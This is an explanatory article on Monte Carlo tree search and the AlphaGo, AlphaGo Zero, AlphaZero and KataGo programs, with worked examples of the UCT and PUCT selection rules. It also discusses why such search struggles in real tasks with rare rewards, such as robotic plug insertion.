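# AlphaGo-style Monte Carlo tree search and its limits in real environments with rare rewards

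## Searching ahead for reward: the basic terms

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a planning method in which a program builds a tree of possible futures by repeated simulation, running more simulations on the branches that look best. The method became famous through AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. A successor, AlphaZero, started with only the rules and defeated the best chess and shogi programs, as Fu (2018) recounts in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*. MCTS has been far less successful in physical and interactive tasks, where programs rarely succeed by chance and every attempt takes time.

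A Go program of this kind can try thousands of continuations in under a second, because each one is only a computation. A robot arm learning to fit a plug into a socket has to physically carry out every attempt. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a Franka arm this task. The arm starts with the plug in its gripper and has at most 190 steps to line it up and push it in, and a person judges whether the plug is fully seated. In one training run that rewarded only success, the arm started with 20 demonstrations and ten human-assisted attempts, and took about 45 minutes to reach ten successes in a row. Across three insertion tasks with the same kind of reward, average success after half an hour of training was about 23%.

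### States, actions and values

Researchers describe both tasks using the vocabulary of the Markov decision process. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions. A locked door with a four-digit keypad is a small example that illustrates all of them.

The agent is whatever chooses the actions, whether a program, a robot or a person. The state is the current situation, here the digits entered so far. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as pressing 7. The transition is the rule that turns a state and an action into a next state, or into probabilities for several next states. For example, pressing 7 after 4-1 leads to 4-1-7. Each transition also returns a number called the reward. The keypad's reward is 1 when the fourth press completes the right code and the door opens, and 0 at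 every other press. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the states and actions along the way form a trajectory.

The size of the search depends on two numbers. The horizon, d, is how many steps ahead the agent has to consider, and the branching factor, b, is how many actions are available in a state. Together they give b^d possible sequences. The keypad has a horizon of four and a branching factor of ten, so it has 10^4, or 10,000, sequences. For Go, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts b at about 250 and d at about 150, which gives roughly 10^360 sequences, too many for any computer ever to list.

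A policy gives a probability to each available action in a state. The simplest policy for the keypad presses every key with probability 1/10. A value function predicts future reward from a state, assuming a particular policy is followed from there on. Under random pressing, the empty keypad has a value of 1/10,000. The value rises to 1/1,000 after one correct digit, 1/100 after two, and 1/10 after three, and it drops to 0 after any wrong digit. Under a policy that always enters the correct code, the empty keypad has a value of 1.

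The formal version attaches a value to each action a in each state s. Under a policy π it is the expected sum of rewards

Q^π(s, a) = E[r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …],

where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The keypad figures take γ as 1.

AlphaGo used both functions to make searching Go manageable. A value function lets the search stop partway through a game and score the position, which reduces the depth of the search. A policy directs the search towards plausible moves, which reduces its breadth. With an accurate value function, an agent could easily solve the keypad by looking one press ahead each time and choosing the digit that leads to the highest value. But an agent that doesn't know the code would first have to get that value function.

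### Late rewards and rare reward states

The Go program and the plug-fitting robot are both rewarded only at the end of a task. Silver and colleagues set the reward in Go to zero at every step before the last, then to +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The tasks are also similar in length, with about 150 moves in a Go game and at most 190 steps for the robot. Researchers call both rewards sparse, meaning that reward comes at few time steps, but there is a large difference between them.

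Every game of Go produces a reward, but only at the end. Even two players who place stones at random finish with a winner and a loser, so an untrained program gets a usable result from its first game. Random presses on the keypad, however, earn 0 in 9,999 episodes out of 10,000, and each failure rules out only one code. The open door is a rare reward state, meaning a rewarded state that an untrained agent almost never reaches because very few action sequences lead to it.

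Changing the lock shows that delay and rarity are separate properties. Suppose the lock gives no reward until the fourth press, then gives a quarter of a point for each digit in the right place. The reward is as late as before, but about 34% of random attempts now receive some reward, and higher scores indicate which attempts are closer to the code. Suppose instead that the door has ten thousand keys, one of which opens it with a single press. The reward is then immediate but exactly as rare as it was with the four-digit code.

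Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, draw a similar distinction and work out how each property affects learning time. They call reward spatially sparse when few actions yield high reward, and temporally sparse when reward follows only after a sequence of actions. Their model is an agent that must finish its movement on a target and earns almost no reward unless it lands close. Let E be the squared distance between the target and the agent's average landing point at the start of training, measured in units of the target's effective size (which includes the agent's own random variation). When E is large, learning time grows roughly as e^(E/2)/E, so an agent that starts five units away needs nearly sixty times as long as one that starts four away. Learning time also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, but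 not with the number of time steps. Late reward only adds a further phase, in which an agent that already hits the target learns to take a straighter path.

That result comes from a very simple model, which tracks the average update over many episodes and so removes the chance variation that makes long episodes hard to learn from in practice. Vastola and Rajan also find that learning time grows polynomially instead of exponentially when the situations the agent meets vary enough from episode to episode.

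Much of the literature treats rarity and delay as one property. The survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists "sparse, delayed rewards" as a single challenge, and illustrates it with a chain of states that becomes harder to explore as it grows. Length does often make rewards rarer. Every digit added to the code makes the door ten times harder to open by luck. Extra steps don't have this effect in Vastola and Rajan's model, because only the sum of the movements matters and the target stays the same size. Length makes a reward harder to find when each added step must also be right. According to *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), random exploration is unlikely to find a reward in reasonable time if the path to it is "long and specific". A game of Go is long, but players don't have to follow a specific path to reach a result.

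How rare a reward is also depends on how the designer defines it and on what the agent does by default. An earlier study of robot insertion, *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* (2017), set up the same kind of task with two different rewards. One gave +10 when the plug came within a small tolerance of its goal in the socket, and nothing otherwise. The other gave credit for partial progress by adding up terms for aligning the plug with the opening and for pushing it in. Demonstrations leave the reward unchanged but bring the agent's early attempts closer to it, so an arm that begins with 20 examples can reach the reward fairly often even when an untrained arm rarely does.

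### What search needs from an environment

Planning by search means working out what an action would lead to before taking it, which requires consequences to be predictable, though not certain. Fu's tutorial starts from a choice between two lottery tickets with unknown odds and prizes. A planner can compare them if it has a black box for each ticket that returns a sample outcome on request. Moerland and colleagues call this generative access, as opposed to descriptive access, which supplies the full table of probabilities. MCTS needs only generative access. The planner then has to decide how often to sample each box and, when one choice leads to another, how far ahead to look.

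Search must also be able to return to earlier states. To compare the ten possible last digits after 4-1-7, a planner has to start from 4-1-7 ten times. Moerland and colleagues call access to an environment reversible if the planner can query any state it likes next, and irreversible if it must continue from the state its last action led to. The real world allows only irreversible access. In the harshest case that *AI Planning* (2024) describes, the agent "only lives once" and can never start again. More commonly, an episode ends and the world resets to a starting state, as when someone takes the plug out of the socket and puts it back in the gripper. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) uses the term local access for settings where the agent can return to any state it has already visited. This is enough for tree search because every node in the tree is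 a state the search has already reached.

An environment is restorable (some researchers say serializable) if a program can save its state, copy it and return to it later. *First return, then explore* (2020) points out that this is possible with any simulator. A keypad that locks permanently after three wrong codes is not restorable. Even in a restorable environment, the program must choose which states to revisit, and *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this choice perhaps the greatest challenge in using the ability to return to earlier states.

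Making that choice requires a way to score unfinished attempts. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes the design that game programs have followed since Alan Turing proposed it for chess in the early 1950s, in which a search function looks ahead and an evaluation function scores how good each position is. Suppose the keypad clicked faintly at every correct digit. A planner that could also take back a press would find the digits one at a time, in at most 40 presses. Without the click, it may have to try all 10,000 codes, even if it could take back any press.

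A planner can get its predictions from a simulator or a learned model. A simulator is a program that returns the next state and reward for any state and action, without acting in the world. A Go simulator is exact because the rules fully define the game. A simulator of a plug and a socket only approximates friction and contact, so a plan that works in the program may fail on the bench. A learned model is a neural network trained on recorded experience to predict the consequences of actions, and it can be used where nobody has written a simulator. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) cites AlphaZero as the example of planning with known rules and Dyna, a design from 1991, as the example of planning with learned rules. A learned model's predictions depend on its data, so a model of the keypad trained on a few hundred failed codes would probably predict that the door never opens.

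The remaining source is the environment itself, the actual door or socket. The outcomes it produces are always correct, but each action takes real time, and the planner can't return to an earlier state to try a different one. Moerland and colleagues observe that the kinds of access that give a planner the most freedom are also the hardest to obtain.

Tree search guided by neural networks mastered Go, chess and shogi, but it has had much less success in real environments where few courses of action ever earn a reward and each trial is slow or impossible to undo. Explanations differ, and two robot experiments from October 2026 provide conflicting evidence. Nie and colleagues kept the same robot but added a learned estimate of progress to the reward, and average success on the three insertion tasks after 30 minutes rose from about 23% to 60%. *AlphaNIST* (2026) kept a simple success-or-failure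 reward for assembly tasks and trained in simulation. Success rose from 38.6% with about a thousand parallel copies of the environment to 97.4% with about 256,000. At that larger scale, a denser reward did worse, at 77.4%.

The first result suggests that the problem is the reward, and the second suggests that it is the lack of a fast simulator. Another explanation is the action space, since a robot joint can move by any amount while a Go player has a few hundred legal moves. Yet another is the value function, which has no reward to predict until an attempt succeeds.

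## Monte Carlo tree search and AlphaGo, 2006 to 2016

Monte Carlo tree search grew out of a simpler method from backgammon, in which a player compares moves by playing each one out to the end of the game many times and averaging the results. Backgammon players call each playout a rollout. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 1996) describes a program that does this during play. The program starts with a base player, which is any program that can pick a move in any position. It simulates each legal move by rolling random dice and letting the base player choose for both sides until the game ends. After thousands of repeats, it plays the move with the best average score.

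This took a lot of computation. A backgammon player has about 20 legal moves on a typical turn, and the best ones often differ by only a hundredth of a point, so telling them apart takes 10,000 or more rollouts for each move. Even when the program dropped hopeless moves early, the base player had to make about a million decisions to choose one move. Tesauro and Galperin ran the program on 16 to 32 processors of an IBM supercomputer.

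Tesauro and Galperin measured the average number of points each player lost per move across 800 test positions. Rollouts cut the loss by a factor of 2.5 for a player that moved at random, and by 3.2 to 3.9 for three simple neural networks. TD-Gammon, Tesauro's much stronger network, was too slow to play out whole games, so the program stopped its rollouts after seven steps and used the network's estimate of the position reached. That cut the loss by a factor of 6.6, although the same network had graded the test positions. Rollouts of 11 steps cut a smaller network's loss by a factor of 4.8, to below what Tesauro and Galperin estimated for the best human players.

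Stronger base players tended to gain more from rollouts. Even with rollouts, the random player lost about twice as many points per move as the weakest network did without them, because its rollouts averaged the results of games between two players moving at random. The method mainly required a simulator, which Tesauro and Galperin did not consider "an undue burden" because nearly all recent successes in reinforcement learning had come from training in simulators.

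### From rollouts to a tree

A rollout player compares moves only at the current position. After that, both sides play like the base player, so a move can look bad because the base player misses the later move that would justify it. The remedy is to compare moves at later positions too, which requires storing those positions in a tree.

Rémi Coulom combined tree search with random games in a Go program called Crazy Stone. Earlier Go programs had done this too, but they permanently discarded moves that looked bad after a few trials. *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006) describes a tree that grows one simulation at a time. Better-looking moves get more simulations, but every move keeps some chance of being selected. Fu credits Coulom with introducing the name "Monte Carlo tree search" and traces the approach to a 2005 algorithm for Markov decision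 processes that Fu co-wrote and Coulom cited.

Coulom also had to decide how to calculate a position's value from the moves below it. The average of all simulations is too low, because it includes moves that a good player would avoid. The maximum, which is the value of the best-looking move, is too high, because with few simulations that move is often just the luckiest. After 128 simulations, the average was about 3 points of Go score too low and the maximum was 37 points too high. After 262,144 simulations, both errors were below one point. Crazy Stone used a mixture of the two. AlphaGo later used the plain average, which approaches the value of the best move as the search spends more of its simulations there.

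Crazy Stone won the gold medal for Go on a small 9×9 board at the 2006 Computer Olympiad in Turin. It was still weaker than GNU Go, a conventional program, and won 36% of their games even with 16 minutes per game. Most of its losses came from tactical sequences too deep for it to find. Coulom wrote that a single tree over the whole game "does not seem reasonable" for the full 19×19 board.

### UCT

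Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed a more principled way to divide up the simulations in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006). They treated each position in the tree as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler wants to play the best machine as often as possible, but can find out which one it is only by trying them all. Kocsis and Szepesvári applied an existing bandit rule, UCB1, at every node and called the result UCT, for UCB applied to trees. In state s, UCT selects the action a with the highest

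Q(s, a) + 2·C_p·√(ln N(s) / N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average result of the simulations that have taken action a from state s. N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search took action a on those visits. The second term is an exploration bonus that shrinks as the search tries an action more often and grows slowly while it tries others, so the search eventually returns to every action. The constant C_p sets the size of the bonus. The search tries any unvisited action first, since the formula would otherwise divide by zero.

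Suppose a position has had 100 visits, split 60, 30 and 10 among its three moves, whose average values are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.40. Setting C_p to 1/√2 gives the original UCB1 rule, with bonuses of about 0.39, 0.55 and 0.96 and total scores of 0.89, 1.10 and 1.36. UCT searches the third move next, even though it has the lowest average, because ten visits are too few to rule it out.

The average value of a move changes as the search finds better replies further down, unlike a slot machine's odds, which stay fixed. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the chance of picking a wrong move still falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. They also tested UCT on artificial games in which each move has a hidden value and the sum of those values decides the winner at the end. With b moves per turn and d turns, UCT needed on the order of b^(d/2) simulations to find the right move, about as many as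 alpha-beta search, the standard method in chess programs. Random sampling without a tree levelled off at a substantial error rate. The reward in these games comes late but is not rare, because every sequence of moves produces a result and every move contributes to it.

### One simulation, step by step

A program using MCTS repeats the same four steps, usually thousands of times, before it makes a move.

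1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the action with the highest score at each node until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. **Expansion.** It adds a new position to the tree. Programs differ on when to do this. Crazy Stone added a position the second time a game passed through its parent, while AlphaGo by default waited until a move had more than 40 visits, because running its networks on each new node was slow.
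3. **Evaluation.** It estimates the value of the position it has reached, by a rollout to the end of the game, a value function, or both.
4. **Backup.** It returns along the path to the root, adding one to the visit count of every action on the path and updating each average. If an action has 30 visits and an average of 0.55, and the new simulation ends in a win worth 1, the average becomes (30 × 0.55 + 1)/31, or about 0.565. In a two-player game, a good result for one side is a bad one for the other, so the program reverses the value at alternate levels.

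The new averages and counts change the scores, so the next simulation may take a different path. Over time the tree grows deep along a few promising lines and stays shallow elsewhere. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. This choice is less sensitive to a few lucky results than picking the move with the highest average. AlphaGo then keeps the part of the tree below the chosen move for its next turn.

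### Why Go resisted exhaustive search

Go has about 250 possible moves per turn and 150 turns per game, compared with about 35 moves and 80 turns in chess. Looking four moves ahead therefore involves about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Chess programs stopped searching before the end of the game and used a good formula to score the positions they had reached, but nobody had managed to write a good one for Go.

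The lack of a good formula for evaluating positions may have mattered more than the size of the game. Coulom points out that Go on a 9×9 board has fewer legal positions than chess and a similar number of moves per turn, yet chess methods failed to beat experienced players. A chess program can search until it reaches a quiet position, with no captures pending, and then count the pieces, but Go positions rarely become quiet in this way.

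MCTS avoided the problem by evaluating positions with rollouts instead of a formula, and programs using it reached strong amateur level. One of them, Pachi, ranked as a 2-dan amateur while running 100,000 simulations per move. AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two kinds of neural network, a policy network to reduce the breadth of the search and a value network to reduce its depth.

Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who spent part of 2026 rebuilding AlphaGo, compares both networks to what a strong player sees at a glance. In *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Jang notes that people often stop a game dozens of moves before the end because both players can already tell who has won. In principle, a program could replace the policy network by running the value network on every possible next position, but that would take up to 361 evaluations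 instead of one evaluation of the policy network.

### Training the networks

Silver and colleagues trained four networks or simpler models in sequence.

The first was a policy network with 13 layers, which learned to predict the moves of strong human players. Its data came from about 29.4 million positions in 160,000 games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan on KGS, an online Go server. After about three weeks of training on 50 GPUs, it predicted the human move 57.0% of the time. The best earlier result from another group was 44.4%.

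The second was a much simpler rollout policy, trained on 8 million positions from another server, Tygem. It relied mainly on small patterns of stones and matched the human move only 24.2% of the time. But it chose a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network, so it could finish a whole game in less time than the policy network took to choose one move.

The third network began as a copy of the first and improved by playing games against earlier versions of itself. Its training used a policy gradient, which adjusts the network's weights ρ after each game by

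Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p_ρ(a | s) / ∂ρ

for every position s and move a. The derivative is the direction in which to change the weights to make the move more likely. The factor z is +1 if the player who made the move won the game and −1 if that player lost. The update therefore makes all of the winner's moves more likely, including the mistakes, and all of the loser's moves less likely, including the good ones.

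These errors cancel out only over a large number of games. Patel's flashcards for the Jang interview illustrate this with two equally strong players who play 100 games of 300 moves each. Perhaps one of those games is decided by a better move, and what can be learned from it is mixed in with some 30,000 moves that carry no useful information. AlphaGo's third network trained on 1.28 million games, which took one day on 50 GPUs. It won more than 80% of its games against the first network and, without using search, 85% against Pachi.

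The fourth was the value network, which predicts the winner from a position. Silver and colleagues first trained it on complete human games, but it memorized the games' results instead of learning to judge positions. Its prediction error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Consecutive positions differ by one stone and share an outcome, so a game of 200 moves provides far less information than 200 independent examples.

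To fix this, the team generated more than 30 million new games and took only one position from each. In each game, the first network played up to a randomly chosen turn, the program made one random legal move, and the third network then played both sides to the end. The value network learned to predict the final result from the position just after the random move. Its error was then 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones. A single one of its evaluations was nearly as accurate as averaging many rollouts by the third network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

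### How AlphaGo chose moves

AlphaGo's selection rule, PUCT, is a variant of one that Christopher Rosin published in 2011. It selects the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where P(s, a) is the policy network's probability for the action, usually called the prior, and c is a constant that controls exploration. An action with a high prior gets a larger bonus, so the search tries it earlier and more often. The bonus also shrinks faster with repeated visits than it does in UCT, because the visit count is no longer under a square root.

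Take the same three moves as before, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and set c to 1.5. The square root of 100 visits is 10, which gives these scores:

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 60 | 0.50 | 1.5 × 0.6 × 10 / 61 = 0.148 | 0.648 |
| Second | 0.3 | 30 | 0.55 | 1.5 × 0.3 × 10 / 31 = 0.145 | 0.695 |
| Third | 0.1 | 10 | 0.40 | 1.5 × 0.1 × 10 / 11 = 0.136 | 0.536 |

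PUCT searches the second move next, whereas UCT would have searched the third. The third move has had few visits in both cases, but this doesn't lead PUCT to search it because the policy network gave it a low probability. If the averages stayed the same, the second move would get the next 14 simulations, and then the first move's score would be slightly higher again.

If the search stopped at 100 visits, the first move would still have the most visits, even though the second has the better average. AlphaGo searched for longer when the most visited move did not have the best average. Unlike the example, AlphaGo set c to 5 and used values from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

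The search took its priors from the first policy network, which imitated people. Silver and colleagues found that this network worked better inside the search than the third one, although the third was the stronger player. They suggest that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while training to win concentrates the probability on a single best move. The value network, however, gave better results when trained on the third network's games.

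At each leaf, AlphaGo combined two estimates:

V = (1 − λ) · v + λ · z.

Here v is the value network's prediction, z is the result of one rollout by the fast policy, and λ sets the balance between them. An equal mix, with λ at 0.5, worked best. The value network estimates the result of a game between strong players, while a rollout gives the exact result of a game between weak ones.

Silver and colleagues also removed one component at a time and measured playing strength in Elo points, a scale on which a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games. The full program on one machine rated 2,890. It lost 474 points without the value network, 713 without rollouts, and 813 when a simpler pattern-based model replaced the policy network. Rollouts therefore contributed more than the value network did. The policy network without search rated 1,517, which shows how much AlphaGo depended on search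 in 2016.

### Hardware and matches

The single-machine version of AlphaGo ran 40 search threads on 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. A larger, distributed version used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs and won 77% of its games against the single-machine version. With five seconds per move, the single-machine version won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, including Crazy Stone, Zen and Pachi. Even when it gave each of these three a four-stone head start, it won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi.

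In October 2015 the larger version of AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional. It won all five formal games, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. It also won three of five informal games played with less thinking time. Silver and colleagues note that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in the match than the chess computer Deep Blue had against Garry Kasparov in the 1990s.

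DeepMind then improved the networks and the search, and moved the program to TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. In March 2016, AlphaGo won a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade, losing only the fourth game. In the fifth, AlphaGo made an early move that Fortune (2016) described as a major mistake. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) that the move looked like a mistake but might have been a creative new idea. The game stayed close until Lee resigned after 280 moves.

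### Why the search can trust its leaves

MCTS only averages and compares the values it gets at the leaves, so more simulations won't correct values that are wrong in a consistent direction. The values are reliable in Go because every game ends in a position that the rules can score exactly.

The value of any earlier position follows from the values of later ones. If v*(s) is the result under perfect play for the player about to move, then

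v*(s) = the result, if the game is over in s;
v*(s) = the highest value of −v*(s′) over all next positions s′, otherwise.

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. A program that can score finished games can therefore evaluate positions one move from the end by trying each move, then positions two moves from the end, and so on. Working back to the opening this way would take far too long, but a network that is accurate near the end can provide the values for a search that starts somewhat earlier.

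Late positions are also the easiest to learn. Jang explains that with almost all the stones on the board, little uncertainty remains about the result, so a network can learn to judge these positions from any reasonable set of finished games. The opening is easy because the chances are close to even and a prediction of 0.5 is about right. The middle of the game is harder, and the network improves there as search carries accurate values back from later positions and training continues on more games. AlphaGo in 2016 did this only partly. Its search carried values back up the tree during play, but its value network learned directly from the results of finished games. Its successors introduced training on the search's own output.

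Jang also describes how this can break down when programs training against themselves always resign once they fall behind. The training data eventually contains no finished positions, and the value network stops evaluating them accurately. Its errors then spread back up the tree, and the search can choose worse moves than the policy network would alone. Jang suggests playing at least 10% of games to the end. AlphaGo was protected against this problem because every rollout and every game used to train its value network ran to the end. Later versions dropped the rollouts and played better, so rollouts are not essential once the value network is accurate enough.

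Jang therefore concludes that a developer should get the value network working before spending much computation on search. This advice is based on experience with one reimplementation, not a controlled experiment. Training on human games is the quickest way to get the network working, but Jang found that random play also works on a small board. About 50,000 random games on a 9×9 board were enough to train a fairly good value function, because many of them ended in positions like those that real players reach. By contrast, 50,000 random attempts at a four-digit keypad would open the door only about five times.

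## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: learning from self-play, 2017 to 2018

The 2016 version of AlphaGo used search to choose its moves, but its networks learned from human games and from the results of finished games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, also used the search results to train its network. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started the program with random weights and the rules of Go, and gave it no human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

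AlphaGo Zero has a single network that takes a position s and outputs p, a probability for every move, and v, a prediction of the game's result between −1 and +1. The search still selects moves with the PUCT rule, using p as the prior. It runs no rollouts, so v alone scores each leaf.

### The training loop

Training repeats four steps.

1. The current network guides a search of 1,600 simulations from the position on the board.
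2. The program turns the visit counts at the root into a set of probabilities, π, and draws its move from them. It then searches for the other side, and continues until the game ends, storing each position with its π.
3. The rules score the finished game. Each stored position gets a result z, which is +1 if the player about to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves towards π and v moves towards z. The retrained network guides the next round of searches.

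The formula for the search probabilities is

π(a) = N(s, a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s, b)^(1/τ),

where N(s, a) is the number of visits to move a and τ is a setting called the temperature. With τ at 1, π(a) is simply the move's share of the visits. AlphaGo Zero used this setting for the first 30 moves of each game to get a variety of positions, then lowered τ almost to zero, which puts nearly all the probability on the most visited move.

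The three moves in the PUCT example have priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and average values of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.40. If those averages stayed the same for 1,600 simulations, the moves would get about 533, 1,032 and 35 visits, and π would be 0.33, 0.65 and 0.02. Training on this target makes the network favour the second move before any search. The next search then needs fewer simulations to favour the same move and can use the rest to look further ahead.

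At the root of each search, the program mixes the network's priors (75%) with random noise (25%) so that the search can try any legal move. To keep the quality of the training games high, it tests the latest network against the best one so far every 1,000 training steps. The two play 400 games, and the new network is used for self-play only if it wins more than 55% of them.

### The loss function

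For each position, training reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a)·log p(a) + c·‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If v is 0.1, which corresponds to a 55% chance of winning, the term is 0.81 after a win and 1.21 after a loss. Over many similar positions, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the average result.

The second term, the cross-entropy, measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. It is lowest when p equals π, and in the example it can fall from about 1.00 to 0.73. The third term penalises large network weights θ, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games. Its coefficient c was 0.0001.

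Earlier methods often trained a policy on one move per position, treating the best-scoring move as right and all others as wrong. Training on each move's share of the visits keeps more of what the search found. In the example, the three moves have 60, 44 and 10 visits after 114 simulations. A target based only on the most visited move would give the first move a probability of 1 and the second 0, although the second has the better average. Later searches would then hardly try the second move, because PUCT scales its bonus by the prior. The visit shares are 0.53, 0.39 and 0.09, so training on them raises the second move's probability from 0.30 towards 0.39.

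Training on the visit distribution also leaves the policy largely unchanged when the search has found no difference in value between moves. Wu (2019) points out in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that if all moves have the same value, PUCT visits them roughly in proportion to their priors, so the target stays close to the network's own probabilities.

Unlike AlphaGo's policy-gradient training, this loop gives every position its own target, regardless of who won the game. In the interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Jang compares this to DAgger, a robotics method. In DAgger, an expert supplies the right action for each state the learner reaches, including states it reached by mistake. For example, if a self-driving car drifts off the road, the expert can still supply the best way to steer back.

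The search can still choose worse moves than the network if it runs too few simulations or its values are inaccurate. At the start of training the values are close to random, so in the first rounds the network mainly learns to identify the winner in nearly finished games. The search produces useful policy targets later, once it has reliable values to compare.

### Why an equally strong opponent matters

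A program that plays itself always meets an opponent of its own strength. Every game of Go has a winner and a loser, so half of the results are wins no matter how badly the program plays.

Suppose instead that a random player had to learn Go by playing the 2016 AlphaGo. It would lose every game, and its network could reduce its value error to zero by predicting a loss in every position. Every leaf of the search would then have the same value, so visits would follow the priors. The policy target would match the current policy, and the program would learn nothing about which moves are better. The same would happen against an opponent that always lost.

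The difficulty also rises with the program's skill, because both sides use the same network. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, its games showed an understanding of territory, influence and which groups of stones could survive. A game from hour 70 involved several battles at once and ended in a win by half a point. AlphaGo Zero came to understand ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, much later in its training than human players do.

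Playing against an equal opponent helps training only if the games reach a result. AlphaGo Zero stopped any game after 722 moves and used Tromp-Taylor rules, which can score any board without deciding which stones are dead. Because every game can be scored, random games on a small board are enough to start training a value function. According to Jang, when a network trains on both 9×9 and full-size boards, what it learns about values on the small board carries over well to the full one.

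In Generals.io, an online strategy game, players try to capture each other's general. *Reinforcement learning · Generals.io* describes a master's thesis project in which agents moving at random on a full-size board almost never did this, so games almost never produced a winner. The project therefore trained its agent to imitate human games before starting self-play. In a task with no opponent, even an episode that ends may not produce a winner.

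### Results in Go, chess and shogi

AlphaGo Zero overtook the Lee Sedol version after 36 hours of training. In their 100-game match, it ran on one machine with 4 TPUs, while its opponent used 48 TPUs across many machines. A second training run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Master used the same kind of network and search, but it was first trained on human games and kept the handmade features and rollouts.

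The new network design also contributed to the improvement. Silver and colleagues trained different designs on the same set of games and found that a residual network, whose layers add corrections to their input, gained more than 600 Elo points over AlphaGo's older design. Combining the policy and value networks gained about 600 more. To test self-play more directly, they trained the new network to predict moves in human games. This version was stronger than the self-taught program at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours.

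Search still made the finished program much stronger. The network trained for 40 days rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, close to the full 2015 AlphaGo's 3,144. With five seconds of search per move, it rated 5,185.

AlphaZero applied nearly the same algorithm to chess and shogi as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained a separate network for each game. They changed the value target to allow for draws, stopped using the symmetries of the Go board, and dropped the 55% test so that self-play always used the latest network. Chess and shogi games that ran too long counted as draws. The program still used the exact rules of each game to generate every position in its search.

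| Run | Simulations per move | Time per move in training | Self-play games | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 1,600 | 0.4 s | 4.9 million | 3 days |
| AlphaZero, chess | 800 | 0.04 s | 44 million | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 800 | 0.08 s | 24 million | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go | 800 | 0.2 s | 21 million | 34 hours |

To train this quickly, AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and another 64 to train the network. In 100-game matches at one minute per move, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It beat the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, and the three-day AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40.

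Chess programs do not usually compete with a fixed minute per move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, reported longer matches with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the other 839. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. It won 91.2% of games against Elmo and, after 13 days of Go training, 61% against AlphaGo Zero.

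AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Its network focused the search on far fewer moves. According to the 2017 paper, MCTS may also be less affected by a neural network's errors than alpha-beta search is. Alpha-beta takes the best value at every level, which can carry the largest error up to the root, whereas MCTS averages many positions, so errors tend to cancel out.

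### Cheaper training since 2018

KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, reached a similar level with far less computation. It also started from random play, and needed only 4.2 million games. Wu trained it on about 27 GPUs for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years, and it surpassed Facebook's ELF OpenGo, which had taken about 74 GPU-years. Wu estimated that AlphaZero's Go run took 41 TPU-years.

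KataGo reduced the computation needed for training partly by varying the length of its searches. The value output learns from a single result per game, so it benefits from more games, even slightly weaker ones. The policy output needs searches long enough to improve on its initial prediction. KataGo therefore ran a full search of 600 simulations on a quarter of its turns and a quick search of 100 on the rest, and trained only on the turns with full searches. This averages 225 simulations per turn, so the same amount of computation produces more than twice as many games as running a full search on every turn.

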